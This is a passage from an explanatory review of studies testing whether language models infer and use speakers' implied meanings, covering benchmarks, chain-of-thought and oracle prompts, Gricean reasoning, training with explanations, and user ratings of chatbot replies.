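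Arai and Ren found that models also make the mistake of reading too much into a remark. In one example, an older sibling confidently asks a younger one, who is struggling with heavy groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as an offer of help, but models chose the interpretation "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." On 400 difficult items, the best of twelve models, OpenAI's o3, scored 67%, against a human average of 88%. (The paper's introduction gives a different best result, 76% for GPT-4o.) Arai and Ren selected these items partly because models and people tended to disagree on them, so the gap would be smaller on ordinary questions.

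The two sets of errors probably differ because the answer options differ. In DRInQ, typically only one of the five options is the literal reading, and the rest are implied meanings that would fit some other situation, so there are more ways to over-interpret than to be too literal. A chatbot that over-interprets might take offence at a kind offer. The 2024 study's scoring criterion wouldn't reliably catch that, because it compares each reply only with a correct reading and a literal one.

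PILAPS is a multiple-choice test, and Cao and colleagues call for future tests in which models have to infer a speaker's meaning and write a suitable response. There is no known rerun of the free-reply test on models from 2025 or 2026. Gemini's scores therefore show that it can recognise what Jane means, but they don't show how it would reply to her.

Other researchers have tested what models produce, though in different ways. Wu and colleagues' 2024 paper *Rethinking Pragmatics in Large Language Models* evaluates free-form answers to social situations. According to Sieker and Zarrieß, it does this both by comparing them with reference answers and by judging which answers are preferred. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, in *On the Same Wavelength?*, use a guessing game in which models act as both speaker and listener. A speaker's clue succeeds if it leads a listener to the right interpretation,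 so the game needs no reference replies, but it tests how models give hints rather than how they answer them.

The most favourable result for models comes from Zhao's University of Washington thesis on polite speech. People and models responded to everyday scenarios in their own words, and human evaluators preferred the models' responses. A current model could therefore plausibly do well on the 85 stories, but a reader can prefer a reply for its polish or warmth even when it misses the speaker's point.

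## Spelling out the intention and being told it

A model that answers Kelly as if she really had a million books to get through may not have inferred that she just wants to read a lot, or it may have inferred this and not used it in the reply. The models in SimpleToM similarly failed to use what they had inferred when they correctly identified that Mary couldn't see the mould but still judged her unreasonable for buying the chips. The literal reply looks the same either way, but fixing the first problem means improving the model's interpretation, while fixing the second means getting the model to use its interpretation when it replies.

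To separate the two, Yerukola and colleagues gave the models increasing amounts of help with the intention and compared the replies. They built on chain-of-thought prompting, which means asking a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Here the reasoning is usually a statement of what the speaker means. Some prompts also include part of the right answer, which they call oracle information.

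### Seven prompts, from no help to the full answer

| Prompt | Help from the experimenters | What happens with Kelly's remark |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The model writes down what it thinks Kelly means, then replies |
| 1 | None, only an instruction to reason counterfactually | The model considers an alternative to clarify the remark (for example, what would follow if Kelly were serious), then replies without stating an intention |
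| 2 | A question about the kind of speech | The model considers whether Kelly is being ironic, writes down her intention, then replies |
| 3 | The fact that the remark is non-literal | The model learns that Kelly isn't speaking literally, writes down her intention, then replies |
| 4 | The kind of speech | The model learns that Kelly is being ironic, writes down her intention, then replies |
| 5 | The true intention | The model learns that Kelly wants to read a lot, and only has to reply |
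| 6 | The true intention and the kind of speech | The model learns that Kelly wants to read a lot and is using irony to say so, and only has to reply |

Prompt 0 can help a model that interprets Kelly correctly but would otherwise not use that interpretation in its reply, because the interpretation is now part of the text it is continuing. It can't correct a wrong interpretation, so a model that writes "Kelly has a list of a million books" will probably reply to that. Prompts 5 and 6 tell the model what the speaker means, so it doesn't have to infer anything. If failed inference were the only problem, and the scoring were perfect, every reply under these prompts should pass. If the models could already infer what the speakers meant, these prompts should improve only slightly on prompt 0.

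Even with the hints in prompts 2 to 4, a model can miss what the speaker means. A model told that Kelly is being ironic might reverse her remark and conclude that she hardly plans to read at all, which is what "a million" would mean from someone who hates books. Similarly, knowing that Jane isn't really talking about the latte doesn't reveal that she wants to avoid talking about the man.

On average, the models replied slightly better under prompts 0 and 1 than without such prompting. Mistral-Instruct reached 60% when it spelled out the intention itself. Giving the models hints about the kind of speech also helped slightly, and giving them the true intention helped most. Mistral-Instruct got the best score, 75%, under prompt 6. In the preprint's abstract, Yerukola and colleagues attribute this score to supplying the intention, but prompt 6 also included the kind of speech. Supplying the intention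 alone generally improved replies too.

Mistral-Instruct's two prompted scores are safer to compare with each other than with the unaided 50–55%, which is an average over all five models rather than Mistral-Instruct's own starting point. At 75% it passed about 13 more of the 85 stories than at 60%, so it evidently did not work out the intention for itself in a fair number of stories.

This fits the finding that models that wrote out more of the intentions correctly, as judged by GPT-4, also replied better. But that comparison is between models, so it could also mean that some models are better overall.

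### What the remaining failures show

Yerukola and colleagues conclude from the missing 25% that models struggle to use an intention even when they have it. On that reading, Mistral-Instruct has more trouble using the intention than inferring it, since supplying the intention raised its score 15 points over chain-of-thought but still left it 25 points short.

Marking errors could change this considerably. Suppose that GPT-4 gives the wrong mark to a share $e$ of both good and bad replies, and that $q$ is the true share of good replies. The score is then

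$$q(1-e) + (1-q)e$$

If GPT-4 and the students made mistakes independently, GPT-4's 77% agreement with the students and their 80% agreement with each other fit an error rate of about 15% for GPT-4 and 11% for each student. At GPT-4's error rate, a score of 75% corresponds to a true rate of about 86%, and a score of 60% to about 64%. Supplying the answer would have raised the true rate by about 21 points and left 14 points of failure unexplained, which would make failed inference the bigger problem. This is only a rough estimate, because the agreement figures come from replies Mistral-Instruct wrote without help, and a score from 85 stories is uncertain by about nine points.

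Some of the other failures may come from the scoring criterion, which counts Leslie's tactful reply about the latte as literal. Knowing what Jane means makes that reply more sensible, but the reply would still fail.

The 75% figure may also overstate how well the models understood the speaker. Under prompts 5 and 6, they worked from almost the same material that GPT-4 had when it wrote the true references. A model that has just read "Kelly wants to read a lot" may well mention reading a lot, which would make its reply more like the reference even if it understood Kelly no better.

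A fairly simple control would help to settle this. The researchers could have given the models the direct versions of the remarks, such as Kelly's plain statement that she wants to read a lot, and scored the replies in the usual way. The models would have nothing to infer, so any failures would be due to the scoring or to generally poor replies. If Mistral-Instruct passed 98% of the time, nearly all of the 25% of replies that failed when it was told the intention would show a real failure to use intentions. If it passed 80%, few of those failures would need that explanation. Yerukola and colleagues don't report such a test, so their evidence that models fail to infer intentions is stronger than their evidence that models fail to use them.

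### Prompts that show how to infer

Prompt 0 makes a model state an intention but gives it no guidance on how to find one. In their 2023 paper, Kim, Taylor and Kang put worked examples of Grice's reasoning into the prompt. In one, Esther asks Juan whether he is going to a party, and he says he has to work late. The worked answer follows much the same steps as the cake example and adds the background knowledge that work usually takes precedence over parties, so Juan means "no". The same kind of reasoning leads to "yes" in another example.

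The model was OpenAI's text-davinci-003, from the GPT-3.5 series. It had to classify an indirect answer as meaning yes or no in each of 492 conversations from the BIG-Bench collection and 600 from LUDWIG.

| Prompt | BIG-Bench | LUDWIG |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 68% | 63% |
| Solved examples without reasoning | 77% | 71% |
| Solved examples with Gricean reasoning | 91% | 87% |

The reasoning also showed how the model reached its answers. In one example, Esther asked whether a man could walk now, and Juan replied that the man was as strong as an ox. The model wrote that such strength suggests he is mobile enough to walk, and answered yes.

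Kim, Taylor and Kang say that the model beat the human average of 86.2%, but its lead was less than one point, which is well within the margin of error on LUDWIG. The detailed scores also suggest that the model gave one of the two answers far too often when it saw only the question. Seeing one example of each answer could partly correct that, which may be a simpler explanation for some of the improvement.

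These gains are much larger than the ones from prompt 0, but the two results don't conflict. Kim, Taylor and Kang's model only had to interpret Juan's answer, whereas Mistral-Instruct had to reply to the speaker. A model could score 91% on their test and still not use its inferences when replying in a conversation. Their prompt also demonstrates a procedure that works for many remarks, while prompt 0 only tells the model to state the intention. The small gain from prompt 0 may therefore reflect too little guidance rather than a limit on how much chain-of-thought can help with inference.

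Worked examples have to suit the task, and oracle prompts have to be written by someone who already knows what the speaker meant. In *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs*, Sato, Kawano and Yoshino (2025) wanted a prompt that would work for any remark. They gave models a summary of either Grice's theory or Relevance Theory, a later account in which listeners expect a remark to be worth the effort of understanding it. They asked the models to reason from that theory and then answer PragMega's multiple-choice questions, including those about polite lies.

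GPT-4o scored 84.2% when it gave only an answer, 87.7% when it reasoned step by step, and 94.0% with the summary of Grice. For Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, ordinary step-by-step reasoning lowered the score from 62.1% to 59.2%, while the summary of Grice raised it to 65.6%. The 520 questions appear to be about 104 stories with the options in five different orders, so a difference of a few points amounts to only a few stories.

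Sato and colleagues also tried some theories that shouldn't have helped. GPT-4o scored 84.0% when told to think in line with graph theory. They also invented a "Distance-Primacy Pragmatic Theory", in which anything a person says from within 50 centimetres counts as a command. GPT-4o scored 86.9% with a full description of this theory and 90.0% with only its name, almost the same as with the name of Grice's theory (90.2%). The word "pragmatic" may be enough to make a model look beyond the literal meaning, and the content of Grice's theory may add a few more points.

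In PILAPS, the bilingual multiple-choice test, Cao and colleagues compared plain questions with two kinds of reasoning prompt. One asked the model to think step by step, and the other asked about the speaker's mental state, such as their true intention. In both cases the model wrote its reasoning, and the researchers then gave it the question again with that reasoning attached. The table gives the English results, averaged over eight models.

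| Prompt | Stories: accuracy | Stories: literal share of errors | Television: accuracy | Television: literal share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 73.5% | 78.9% | 49.6% | 52.4% |
| Step by step | 74.6% | 80.4% | 48.3% | 54.7% |
| Speaker's mental state | 76.2% | 73.1% | 52.9% | 50.7% |

Step-by-step reasoning slightly raised the share of errors that were literal, and questions about the speaker's mental state lowered it. The Chinese results moved in the same directions. But a larger share doesn't always mean more literal errors. On the English stories, the models made about 21 literal errors per 100 answers with plain questions, 20 with step-by-step reasoning and 17 with the mental-state questions. Step-by-step reasoning increased the number only on television dialogue, from about 26 to 28.

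The most successful of the mental-state prompts asked what the speaker thought or wanted beyond the literal meaning, which resembles the hint in prompt 3. But rejecting the literal reading doesn't necessarily lead a model to the right one. On the stories, wrong non-literal readings rose from 7% to 10% of errors. The strongest model, Gemini-3.5-Flash, did worse with the mental-state prompts, and its overall English score fell from 93.5% to 91.8%. These prompts seem to help mainly models that still have trouble with the inference.

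### Training on written-out reasoning

A developer can also train a model to reason about implied meanings, so that it needs no special prompt. Sravanthi, Maharaj and colleagues (2025) did this in *Understand the Implication* with three small models of one to two billion parameters. They trained the models on questions with indirect answers, such as "Can you make a cake?" answered with "Can birds fly?" One version of each model learned only whether the answer meant yes or no, while another also learned from a short explanation of why, written by GPT-4o-mini.

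With ordinary training on examples, the explanations helped all three models. Gemma-2-2B improved from 82.2 to 93.3 on F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 100, and matched a Llama model with 70 billion parameters without this training. The explanations helped less consistently in preference training, in which a model learns to favour a good answer over a bad one, and they lowered Gemma's score from 88.5 to 84.2. Two of the three test sets contained answers written by GPT-4o-mini, so the scores may be higher than they would be for indirect answers written by people.

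Sravanthi and colleagues then checked whether Gemma's reasoning matched its answers, and found that the reasoning was correct in 29% of the wrong answers. In one example, someone is asked about big plans for the weekend and says, "I have a number of things to do this weekend." The model wrote that this person probably had significant commitments, but then answered "no".

This is a clear case of a model failing to use an inference, even though the reply was a single word. But if Gemma was right about 93% of the time, correct reasoning led to a wrong answer in only about 2% of all cases, far below the 25% that Mistral-Instruct failed even when it had the intention. Writing a suitable reply is harder than choosing between yes and no, but the contrast is another reason to suspect that the scoring accounts for some of Mistral-Instruct's failures.

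### Whether people prefer the replies

None of these reasoning tests involved replying to anyone. Hota and Jokinen (2025), in *Implicature in Interaction*, tested whether chatbot users prefer a model's replies when it has information about their intention. They wrote 30 messages of the kind people send to chatbots. The sender wants information in ten of them, wants guidance in another ten, and is expressing a feeling in the rest. For instance, "My laptop is slow and keeps crashing" counts as a request for guidance.

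Five models, including GPT-4o and Mistral-7B-Instruct, replied to the messages with and without a description of the class. In the main experiment, 84 people each rated 20 replies from 1 to 5 for relevance and quality, without seeing the two versions side by side. The description raised both ratings by about 0.27 points. This gain is much smaller than the differences between models, since the weakest model's quality ratings were 1.2 points below average.

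In a follow-up, 29 people saw pairs of replies and preferred the one written with the description 67.6% of the time. But Hota and Jokinen used only ten pairs, chosen from those with a large difference in the earlier ratings. They point out that the figure therefore doesn't estimate how often people would prefer such replies in general.

The description revealed the intention but also included instructions for the reply. For a request for guidance, the instruction was to provide "actionable steps or directions". Some messages left little to infer. One sender describes a dying laptop and then asks outright for replacements that suit a graphic designer. The gain may reflect better instructions about the form of the reply as much as a better understanding of what people implied.

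A working chatbot would have to identify the class itself. When the researchers had models do this, GPT-4o agreed with the most common human choice on 26 of the 30 messages and Mistral-7B-Instruct on only 16. Yet Mistral's replies, like GPT-4o's, were among the highest rated. A model can apparently reply well to a message even if it would mislabel the purpose, perhaps because a good answer often serves more than one purpose. Advice about a slow laptop, for example, is useful whether the owner wants an explanation or a repair.
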